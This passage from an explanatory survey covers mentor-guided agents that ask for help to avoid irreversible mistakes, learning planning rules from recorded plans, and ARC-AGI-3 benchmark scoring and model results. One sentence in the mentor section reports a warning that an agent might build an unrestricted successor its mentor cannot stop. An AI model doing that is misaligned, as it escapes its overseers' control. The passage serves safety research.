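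This agent can have several mentors. To learn from them, it also hands control to one of them at random, less and less often but for longer each time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it falls noticeably short of its best mentor on at most about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause a given event that a short program can recognise. But the share of time taken up by random handovers falls slowly. On the schedule in their theorem, with γ = 0.99, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion.

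Both safety theorems cover good events as well as bad ones, so if nobody has ever reached the agent's goal, a sufficiently cautious agent leaves it to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't achieve an outcome that takes more skill than its mentors have. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can formally verify that those mentors are safe.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

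Plaut and colleagues wanted a guarantee for environments with infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same state twice. Each state is a list of n numbers. The agent gets a single run without resets, and some mistakes are permanent. It starts with no knowledge of the dynamics and never observes a reward. It observes only the states it passes through and, when it asks, the action the mentor would take.

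To apply advice about one state in another, Plaut and colleagues rely on an assumption they call *local generalization*. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding disaster when the agent takes action a in state s, and let π be the mentor's policy. Then for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖.

The paper assumes that if the agent is in state s and does what the mentor would do in s′, its chance of avoiding disaster differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the states. It makes a similar assumption about where actions lead. For example, a spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer at 3 mm as at 3.1 mm. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the paper argues, a good description of the state would have to put the two cases far apart.

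SafeMDP, which judges the safety of new states from nearby measurements, has to know how quickly the hazard can change. This agent doesn't need to know L, but it must measure distances between states. The local generalization assumption is necessary in some form. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper that dealt only with safety, not reward, proves that without it no agent can guarantee avoiding catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

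At each step, a prediction algorithm guesses what the mentor would do. The agent follows the prediction if the mentor took the same action in a state within distance ε of the current one, counting only states where the agent asked because they were unfamiliar. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random to train the predictor.

The proof has three stages, and each turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The numbers below are for n = 1, T = 10,000 and L = 1, with constants and logarithms left out.

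Suppose the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. An algorithm that learns the right answer after every step can predict the mentor with a number of mistakes that grows only as log T, where T is the number of steps. If it learns the answer on only a random tenth of the steps, it makes about ten times as many mistakes.

The familiarity rule ensures that when the agent makes a mistake, the mentor has taken the same action in a state at most ε away, so each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of disaster. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, ten mistakes add at most 0.1. For a run of 100 million steps, the designer chooses ε = 0.0001 and the agent makes about 100 mistakes, which add at most 0.01. The risk for the whole run shrinks as the run gets longer because the designer chooses ε and the rate of random requests based on the run's length, T.

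*From little damage to high reward.* A bad move may leave the agent in a worse state for the rest of the run, where it loses at most 1 unit of reward per step. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret over T steps is at most T + 1 times the total damage from the second stage. For the run of 10,000 steps, this bound is about 1,000, or a tenth of the maximum possible reward. For the run of 100 million steps, it is a hundredth of the maximum.

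They prove that both the regret and the number of requests grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic and constant factors. The theorem requires either that the next state is never too predictable or that the class of policies meets a stricter limit on complexity. As far as they know, this is the first guarantee of its kind for an infinite environment with irreversible mistakes. Kosoy's agent can outperform a clumsy mentor, while this one only aims to match its mentor. However, Kosoy's theorem covers only finitely many states.

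### What the exponent means in practice

The exponent comes from balancing requests against regret. To have a familiar state within ε of every point in an n-dimensional space, the agent needs about (1/ε)ⁿ requests. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), so this comes to T^(n/(n+1)). The agent also makes k requests at random. It then makes about T/k mistakes, each of which does damage of up to ε, and each unit of damage can lose T steps' reward. The regret is therefore about T²ε/k. Setting this equal to k gives

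k² = T²ε = T^((2n+1)/(n+1)), so k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

This is slightly more than the number of requests needed to cover the space. Ignoring constants again, the totals are:

| Dimensions n | Requests in 10,000 steps | Requests in 100 million steps | Run length at which the agent asks on 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 6,600 | 43 million | 10²² |
| 100 | 9,600 | 91 million | 10²⁰² |

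The regret grows in the same way. Even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so an agent that compared raw images would in effect ask all the time. Plaut and colleagues concede that for large n the bounds are "only barely sublinear" and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. They also note that an earlier bound for infinite environments where the agent can recover from any error has the same exponent, so irreversible mistakes don't seem to be the reason it is so high.

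### Agents that have asked for help

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents on control tasks in which they could get permanently stuck, for instance by pushing an object off a table. When that happened, the agent could call a person to reset the environment. A network estimated whether the present state was reversible, and the agent called when the estimate fell below 0.5.

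The person also labelled past states to train this network. Few labels were necessary, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. A person can find the first irreversible state in a 10,000-step recording with about 14 labels, by checking the middle state and then repeatedly checking the middle of the half that remains. The agent received a penalty for irreversible states and so learned to avoid them. On difficult object-moving tasks, it needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

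These agents learned about traps partly by falling into them, which was acceptable only because a person could get them out. Cohen and colleagues tested an agent, Mentee, that asks a mentor for help beforehand. The more Mentee expects to learn from handing control to its mentor, the more likely it is to do so. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both its weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents, which explore for themselves.

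Later work looks more closely at when to ask. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which an agent trains without interacting with the expert, then must decide when to hand over control in a changed environment. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses records of past interventions to train a robot to ask only when help is likely to be useful. In real-time missions with human supervisors, the robot explored more efficiently and raised fewer unnecessary alerts. It also supported novice supervisors better without reducing expert supervisors' performance.

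### When the mentor is wrong or slow

A mentor's knowledge has to come from somewhere. Kosoy replies that for any task a person can do, the knowledge already exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the machine. Much of it is intuitive, so answering an agent's requests may be easier than writing it all down. Cohen and Hutter add that the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. A person may not notice that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, but is also unlikely to perform it by accident. A mentor who only has to choose its own actions therefore needs less knowledge than a supervisor who has to veto the agent's. These replies are convincing for surgery or driving, but they don't help in an environment that nobody understands, where the mentor may make the same disastrous mistake as the agent.

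Mentors also make mistakes. Plaut and colleagues' agent copies a mentor's bad habit and carries it over to similar states. Kosoy's agent can improve on an inefficient mentor, but it counts an action as safe because the mentor would take it, so it has no protection from a mentor who enters traps. Even rare mistakes add up. If one answer in 10,000 is fatal, an agent has about a 10% chance of disaster after asking 1,000 times and a 48% chance after asking 6,600 times.

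A mentor who is safe when working alone may not be safe when taking over from an agent. A careful driver who never skids may not know what to do if the agent hands over the wheel in the middle of a skid. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem and call for research on how often mentors could avoid bad events after such a handover. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

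All these theorems assume that the mentor responds before the environment changes. A rover on Mars can usually stop and wait for an answer, but a helicopter in trouble can't. If an agent has one minute to choose between the two doors, a mentor who takes two minutes to answer can't help. The familiarity rule makes this worse, because the agent asks only once it is already in the unfamiliar state. With a slow mentor, it would have to predict the unfamiliar state and ask in advance, or have a safe way to wait. Jiang and colleagues address a related problem, that a robot may ask too late and suffer a long stoppage or a failure it can't recover from. Their robot learns when to ask, but this doesn't shorten the time a person takes to answer.

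### Can a network tell that a state is unfamiliar?

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee depends on the agent measuring exactly how far it is from the states it has asked about. They argue that this is easier than building a full description in which similar situations are always close together. But they also compare it to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they say that building such a detector is a major open problem. Researchers are still working on that problem for agents that learn from reward, as in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

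An imperfect detector could do a lot of harm. In the run of 10,000 steps with n = 1, the ten expected mistakes add at most 0.1 to the risk of disaster, because each happens close to a state where the mentor took the same action. If the detector wrongly classifies one unfamiliar state as familiar, a mistake there can add as much as 1, ten times the total of the other ten. A detector that wrongly classifies familiar states as unfamiliar is safer, but the agent then keeps asking about states it could handle by itself.

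The pessimistic agents don't need a separate detector, because their beliefs already include worlds in which something new turns out badly. In the general case, though, those beliefs cover all computable worlds, and no computer can calculate them exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate them, since some recent research attributes the networks' success to a similar preference for simple explanations. They say experiments are needed to find out whether such an agent can be cautious enough to be safe and still be useful.

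## Planning with action rules learned from recorded plans

A mentor has to be available when the agent has a question. Some agents have nobody to ask and can't risk experimenting, but they have records of plans that a person or another machine carried out successfully. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, give the example of tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a patient's body. The robots' first plan has to work because they probably couldn't make a new one if it failed.

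Stern and Juba showed how to learn action rules from recorded plans so that, under certain assumptions, every plan made with those rules works. The drawback is that the agent sometimes concludes that a reachable goal is unreachable.

### Preconditions, effects and plans

*Classical planning* deals with a single agent that sees the whole state of its environment and whose actions always have the same result in the same state. A state is a list of facts, such as "the key is in hand" or "the lamp is off". An action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true. All other facts stay as they were. The goal is also a list of facts, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where all the goal facts hold.

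A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If it rules out every sequence, the goal is unreachable under the rules it used. These rules are the agent's model, and they are much shorter than a full transition function. Twenty true-or-false facts allow about a million states, but the rule for opening a door needs to mention only two or three of those facts.

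### Learning from what worked

For each action, the method of Stern and Juba goes through the records as follows:

1. Start by assuming that the action requires every possible fact and changes nothing.
2. Each time the action appears in a record, cross off every precondition that didn't hold just before it.
3. Add to the effects every fact that held just after the action but not just before.

If s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it, the learned preconditions are the intersection of all the recorded s, and the learned effects are the union of all the differences s′ \ s.

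Suppose an agent has three records of the action "open the door":

| | Key in hand | Lamp | Window | Door before | Door after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | yes | on | open | shut | open |
| Record 2 | yes | on | shut | shut | open |
| Record 3 | yes | on | open | shut | open |

The window was sometimes open and sometimes shut, so the method excludes it from the preconditions. The learned preconditions are that the key is in hand, the lamp is on and the door is shut, and the learned effect is that the door is open. The lamp doesn't actually affect whether the door opens.

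Any plan made with these rules works. An action's real preconditions held every time the action succeeded, so step 2 never removes them. The agent can therefore take the action whenever the learned rule permits it.

The learned rule also predicts the result correctly when the records don't show all the effects. Suppose that opening the door also switches the lamp on. The lamp was already on in all three records, so step 3 found no change. For the same reason, "lamp on" is still a learned precondition. The agent therefore opens the door only when the lamp is already on, and the missing effect makes no difference. The same holds for any effect that has never shown up as a change.

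The proof assumes that actions have fixed results, that the records are complete and correct, and that an action's preconditions are a list of facts that must all hold. If the door opened with either a key or a code, one record of each would make the method cross off both as preconditions, and the agent would plan to open the door without either. Juba, Le and Stern explain in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) how to allow for either-or conditions of limited length, but the method then needs many more records.

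### The lamp that can't be lit

In a new problem, the agent has the key and wants the door open, but the lamp is off and the bulb has blown. The learned rule for opening the door requires the lamp to be on, so the planner reports that the goal is unreachable, although the agent could reach it in one step. Adding a fourth record, in which someone opened the door with the lamp off, removes the extra precondition, and the planner then finds the plan.

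With only three records, the agent can't safely drop the lamp from the rule, because the records fit equally well with a house where the lock is electric and shares a circuit with the lamp. In that house, the plan would fail. Juba and colleagues prove that any other rules that fit the records and are sure to be safe permit only plans that these rules also permit. The agent on the grid that stayed at the start because it predicted pits that weren't there could have checked by taking a step, but this agent isn't allowed to try an action that might fail.

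Stern, Lamanna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* that a planner can solve most problems with learned rules that contain many unnecessary preconditions, if those preconditions nearly always hold. But a single unnecessary precondition that can't be met in a key state can make many problems unsolvable. They therefore recommend testing how many problems a planner can solve with the rules, as well as comparing the rules with the correct ones line by line.

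### How many records are enough

Stern and Juba's original method learns about each object separately, so the agent can't use a record of a truck driving from A to B to learn about driving from B to C. Juba and colleagues write the rules with placeholders, such as "move *truck* from *place* to *place*", so one trip counts as evidence about every such move. Their basic method assumes that an action never uses the same object in two roles.

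The number of records needed depends on n, the number of ways in which a fact could be relevant to an action. In a small delivery problem, moving a truck involves two possible facts, that the truck is at the first place or at the second. Loading involves three, the truck's place, the package's place and whether the package is on the truck. Unloading involves the same three, so n = 8. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rules are enough to solve all but a fraction ε of solvable problems if the number of records is at least

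m = (2n·ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For ε = δ = 5%, this comes to 412 records, however many trucks, packages and places there are. Juba and colleagues give 324 because they count only two kinds of fact, which makes n = 6.

In practice, far fewer records may be enough. In tests on twelve standard planning problems, Juba and colleagues recovered the correct rules from one or two records for each problem. A single record can contain dozens of actions in different states, but the bound must also hold for records that are much less informative.

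The bound assumes that future problems come from the same distribution as the recorded problems. If the lamp is off in one problem in 20, there is a 36% chance that it is on in all of the first 20 records, but only a 0.6% chance that it is on in all of the first 100. If the agent moves to a house where the lamps never work, the bound no longer applies, and the agent may report every locked room as unreachable. Its plans remain safe there as long as the actions still work the same way, because the safety proof doesn't depend on how often each kind of problem comes up.

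### Unreachable, or merely unknown

If the agent misses only 5% of reachable goals, a much larger share of its "unreachable" reports can still be false. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 goals are reachable. The agent wrongly reports 45 of them as unreachable and correctly reports the 100 unreachable goals, so 31% of its 145 "unreachable" reports are false. If 990 of the goals are reachable, 83% are false. Stern and Juba show how to choose ε to limit this share. Limiting it to 5% when 90% of goals are reachable requires an ε of about 0.6%, which takes around 3,500 records in the delivery problem.

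*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) adds a second, optimistic set of rules, which permits everything that the records don't exclude. If the cautious rules yield a plan, it will work. If even the optimistic rules yield none, the goal is unreachable. If only the optimistic rules yield one, the agent doesn't know whether the goal is reachable. This last answer is correct in the house with the blown bulb, because after three records the optimistic rule for opening the door has no preconditions.

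Failures can also refine the optimistic rules. If someone tries the door without the key while the lamp is on, and it stays shut, only the missing key can explain the failure, so the key is a precondition. If the lamp was off as well, the failure shows only that the key, the lit lamp, or both are necessary. Neither failure changes the cautious rules. The optimistic rules have a weakness too. They allow an unrecorded action to have any effect, so every goal looks possible as long as the agent has one such action available.

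An agent that is allowed to fail can learn more about the rules by trying actions. In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) have their agent plan with the cautious rules first. If that doesn't work, it tries a plan made with the optimistic rules, and if that fails too, it explores. After fewer than 100 practice problems in each of nine domains, it could solve most of the test problems. But they assume that a failed action changes nothing. If a failed action can do damage, such as snapping the wrong key off in a lock, it may make the goal permanently unreachable.

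### Noisy and incomplete records

Errors in the records can make the cautious method unsafe. If a camera misses the key in one record out of 100, step 2 crosses the key off, and the agent will plan to open the door without it. Juba and colleagues think the method could handle random errors if the error rates are known or the same for every fact, but the rules would then be safe only with high probability.

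*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping many candidate rules and scoring them. A wrong prediction lowers a rule's score but doesn't eliminate the rule, and simpler rules start with higher scores. The agent then tries actions for which its highest-scoring rules predict different effects. It can learn effects that depend on the circumstances, for example that wiping a plate with a dirty sponge makes the plate dirtier.

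After 100 actions in each of six simulated domains, this agent solved 70% to 100% of the test tasks, depending on the domain. A version of the cautious method extended to such effects solved 0% to 100%, although it learned from expert demonstrations. Jewett and colleagues attribute its failures in the larger domains to overly strict conditions. They also tested both methods on a real robot arm, where about 5% of the data was wrong. Their own method solved all 15 tasks, while the cautious method's rules didn't yield a plan for any of the ten tasks that involved stacking magnetic blocks.

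Records can also be incomplete. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning rules from series of images in which parts of the scene are hidden. Across six domains, the actions had 90 preconditions and effects in total. The method correctly identified 88 or 89 of them on average, depending on what was hidden, while an earlier method identified 61 to 68.

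But their method also treated irrelevant facts as relevant, in between 65 and 77 of the 101 cases where a fact had nothing to do with the action. Kikaj and colleagues trace this to the same ambiguity as with the lamp, since records of successes show what was true at the time but not what was necessary. They suggest either collecting records in which the irrelevant facts are sometimes false, like the fourth record of the door, or preferring rules with fewer conditions. The second remedy is riskier because the three original records fit a rule with no preconditions just as well, so a learner that preferred simple rules would drop the requirement for the key along with the one for the lamp.

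Other researchers have studied when incomplete records are enough, in principle, to learn action rules. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) proves that its algorithm is correct and complete for one type of incomplete record. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, work out the conditions for three more general cases.

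### Rules written by language models

A language model can write planning rules from a description in ordinary language, without any records. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a Gemma model wrote rules with correct syntax in 92.5% of cases, compared with 37.7% for GLM 4.7 Flash and 6.6% for Llama 4 Scout. The weaker models often repeated the same invalid correction until they ran out of attempts. Some agents for the ARC-AGI-3 games use models written as ordinary programs instead of planning rules.

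*AlgoPilot* (2026) reports that GLM-5 solved 47 to 55% of tasks by writing files for a planner, while Qwen3-Coder solved fewer than 8%, mostly because it wrote Python code instead. None of the failures came from a valid plan that gave the wrong answer. In 600 of GLM-5's 1,329 failures, the planner received the files but found no plan, because the files were malformed or described an unsolvable problem. So when a planner works from rules that a model wrote, its failure to find a plan is very weak evidence that the goal is unreachable.

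Testing and revising the rules can help a great deal. *UniDomain* (2025) learns rules from demonstrations by robots. Among its failed first attempts, 48% had syntax errors, 39% lacked a critical action and 35% contained contradictory conditions or effects. Repeated testing and revision fixed all of these. When the robots planned with the finished rules, however, a third of the remaining failures happened because the rules lacked an action or a type of fact that the task required.

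*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests language models on correcting faulty rules. It argues that even when a model's corrections closely match the right ones, the corrected rules must also pass nearly every test before the model can work unsupervised.

### Plans that work and still do damage

A plan can reach its goal as predicted and still have an effect that nobody wanted. Suppose the three records also show that the cat was inside before the door opened and outside afterwards. "The cat is outside" then becomes a learned effect of opening the door. But if the goal mentions only the door, the planner will accept a plan that lets the cat out.

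*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) argues that learned rules make such oversights more likely. People who write the rules by hand have to think about the part of the world they are describing, and they usually write the goal at the same time. Someone who sets a goal for learned rules may not know that the rules mention a cat, or may misunderstand what a term refers to. People without training may also expect the planner to use common sense.

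Klassen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. The oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon, so the truck reaches its goal but the animals can no longer reach theirs. If the truck cleans up a few patches of oil, it can reach the factory and leave the animals a way through. A planner can find this solution by minimising the number of goals that become unreachable for others, but someone has to tell it what those goals might be. It can instead minimise the number of facts it changes, which doesn't require knowing others' goals but treats harmless and harmful changes alike.

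The truck's rules were written by hand, and Klassen and colleagues don't measure how often learned rules lead to such damage. They see an advantage in learned rules, which may describe many more facts than a person would bother to write down. A planner can avoid letting the cat out only if its rules mention the cat, so Klassen and colleagues urge researchers to learn more of an action's effects than a particular task requires.

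For the cautious method, however, the bound grows with the number of facts, because each additional fact could play the same role as the lamp. In a house with ten actions and 20 facts, any of which might matter to any action, n is 200, and the bound for ε = δ = 5% is about 8,800 records. With 40 facts, it is about 17,600.

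## ARC-AGI-3: games whose rules the player must discover

An agent can learn action rules from recorded plans only if somebody has already carried out plans in that environment. A person who opens an unfamiliar computer game without a manual has no such records and must press buttons to find out what they do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games that tests how efficiently AI agents can do this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests and competitions, released it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That month the best language models scored under 1%, and in November one of them scored 100%.

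### What the player has to work with

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A game may let the player use up to five keys, an undo key and clicks on single cells, and most of the challenge is to find out what these do. The grid changes only when the player acts. The player gets no instructions, so it starts without knowing the transition function or what counts as winning. Its clearest sign of success is that one level ends and the next begins.

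Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games rely only on basic ideas: that objects persist and can collide, that one shape can enclose another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. A player who already has these ideas can dismiss most conceivable rules before making a move, much as the rover could judge a new slope by assuming that neighbouring slopes are similar.

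ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each candidate game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could finish all of them. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 secret, half for testing commercial language models and half for its competition. The secret games are harder than the published ones and rely mostly on different rules.

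### How the score counts actions

For each level, let h be the number of actions a person needed and a the number the agent needed. The person is the middle one among those who finished the level, or the slower of the middle two. The agent's score for the level is

(h / a)².

If the person took 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent scores (10/100)² = 1%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. An agent that takes fewer actions than the person gets a little extra credit, up to a limit, but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

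Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with six levels, the first has 1/21 of the weight (4.8%) and the sixth has 6/21 (28.6%). The agent has to complete the levels in order, and a level it doesn't complete scores 0. The final score is the average over all games.

To save money, the official test stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median person. In the example, the limit would be 50 actions. Finishing on the 50th action would earn 4%, so the 1% score can't occur in the official test. The limit also means that an agent that finishes every game, however slowly, can't score below 1% overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. If all 55 test games have six levels, an agent would get that score by matching the human baseline on the first level of five games and finishing no other levels.

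The count includes the actions an agent takes to learn the rules. For people, *ARC-AGI-3* separates these from the actions needed to complete a level by comparing the best first attempt with the fewest actions that someone who already knew the game would need. The difference is a kind of regret, measured in moves. Reasoning between moves doesn't add to the count, so an agent does better to work out the result of a move in advance whenever it can.

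### Where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the reasoning in each run, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 doesn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so they ran it in a separate mode that asked for more explanation. Those explanations may differ from the reasoning that produced its official score.

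The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus knew by move 4 that one key rotated a container, and by move 6 it had seen another key apply paint. It scored 0% because it hadn't worked out that the goal was to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen, so it never combined the two actions by turning the container and then dipping it.

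Both language models also mistook the games for ones they knew from their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combinations of keys, for the bat-and-ball game Breakout. A familiar game can suggest useful hypotheses, but these resemblances were only visual, and the agents used their actions to test moves that would have made sense in the familiar game.

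The third failure was winning a level without learning the rule the next one required. In ar25, Opus recognised by move 4 that movements were mirrored, and it cleared the first level. On the second level, it discovered the new rule it needed at move 227: the player can move the mirror's axis. It then turned to imaginary rules about punching holes.

Opus settled early on one theory, often the wrong one, and acted on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, it also mentioned the mirror but then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. If we treat each model's theories as a belief over possible transition functions, Opus's belief narrowed too soon and GPT-5.5's hardly narrowed at all.

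### A wrong rule that won

The clearest example of a misleading success is ka59, a game with two target outlines and two characters that the player can switch between. Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite falsely believing that a click teleports the active character. The second level required the player to push objects and match them to shapes. But the first win seemed to support Opus's theory, which it simplified to clicking on each target to fill it. ARC Prize reports that the run never recovered and that Opus scored 2.04% on the game.

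An agent can win with a wrong rule if that rule predicts the same results as the right one for the moves the agent makes. Suppose that clicking on a character switches control to it, but the player thinks a click teleports their current character to the clicked cell. If the player clicks only on the second character, both theories predict that the player will then control a character at that spot. Clicking on an empty cell would distinguish the theories, because only the teleporting theory predicts that a character will appear there.

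This test takes one action. If it raises the total for a level from 37 actions to 38, the agent's score for that level falls by about 5%. For the first of six levels, that is about a quarter of a percentage point of the game's score, while the second level is worth about 9.5 points. The test is well worth running, but an agent that treats winning as proof of its theory will see no reason to run it.

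The planner that had never seen the door opened with the lamp off kept an unnecessary condition in its rule, whereas Opus kept a rule that predicted success for clicks that would fail. Opus could disprove its rule by trying such a click, which does little harm in a game, but it had to interpret the failure as evidence against the rule.

### From under 1% to 100%

The scores rose fastest between July and September 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. The GPT-6 score depends on the software that connects the model to the game, often called a *harness*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the same kind of gap in the latest results.

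| Language model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The ranking depends on the setup too. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points on the standard setup.

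ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must come from runs with the adapter, because an agent that did so well on the standard setup would have scored far above 62.7%. The result is the best evidence that Astra wasn't just trying things until something worked, because that approach can eventually finish a level but usually takes more actions than a person who has understood the game.

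### What the agent can remember

Neither setup gives the agent the rules of a game. The setups differ in how much of its own thinking the agent keeps from one move to the next. In the standard setup, the language model keeps the notes it chooses to write but loses the reasoning behind its moves. The adapter preserves that reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read. When a conversation gets long, the adapter also condenses the earlier part, a step called *compaction*.

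OpenAI had tried both changes, retained reasoning and compaction, in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup then dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the limit allowed only about 43 grids. With the two changes, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) highlights cd82, the game with the paint container. No leading language model on the official leaderboard had got past the game's first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two changes.

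An agent that forgets a fact has to use more actions to learn it again. The agent that quickly learned the corridor's buttons would have had to repeat many of its steps if it had kept losing its records.

For Astra, memory made more difference than thinking time. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort on the standard setup (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Extra reasoning did help on the standard setup, where memory was short. Going from medium to maximum effort raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra finished games in fewer moves.

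ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about which setup is fairer. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize thinks a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison between language models fair. OpenAI replied that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the language model. The adapter seems better for testing whether an agent can learn unfamiliar rules, because the people who supplied the baseline kept their memory between turns and could remember why they had made their last move. But scores with and without the adapter shouldn't be mixed. Constantin criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

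### Mapping a game one picture at a time

The best early agents for these games relied on search. The foundation held a preview competition in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three secret ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It was a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, so it tried fewer actions that did nothing. Blind Squirrel, which built a graph of the game from the pictures it received, came second with 6.71%.

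In such a graph, each picture is a point and each action is an arrow to the picture that followed it. An agent can use the graph to explore systematically:

1. If the current picture has an untried action, take it and record where it leads.
2. Otherwise, find the shortest route through the graph to a picture that still has an untried action, and go there.
3. Stop when the level ends.

The record-keeping agent explored the corridor this way. If actions have fixed results and the agent can always return to earlier states, it will eventually try every action in every state it can reach. The graph is a model because it gives the next state for every action the agent has tried.

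Each arrow describes only one action in one picture, and in a game with clicks, a single picture offers 4,096 different actions. If a person needs 10 actions for the level, the official test stops the agent after 50. By then it has tried about 1% of the clicks available in the first picture. Without that limit, an agent that found the right click only after trying all 4,096 would score about 0.0006%. A person who clicks on one block and sees it turn will expect the other blocks to do the same, and so learns about many actions from a single click.

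Graphs also go wrong if two different situations look the same. The foundation builds its own graphs to check new games, and it can avoid this problem because it can see the hidden part of the state. It uses the graphs to estimate how often random play wins. To be accepted, a level must be won by random play at most once in 10,000 attempts, although tutorial levels can be much easier. In the first level of ls20, random play wins once in 355 attempts.

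### Writing the rules down

The more successful agents express what they learn as general rules. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and tracking the state in its own shorthand. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of an example from the game s5i5. Astra used a few dozen characters to record the current level, the direction a hub was pointing and the lengths of several mechanisms. It also listed which controls performed which operations.

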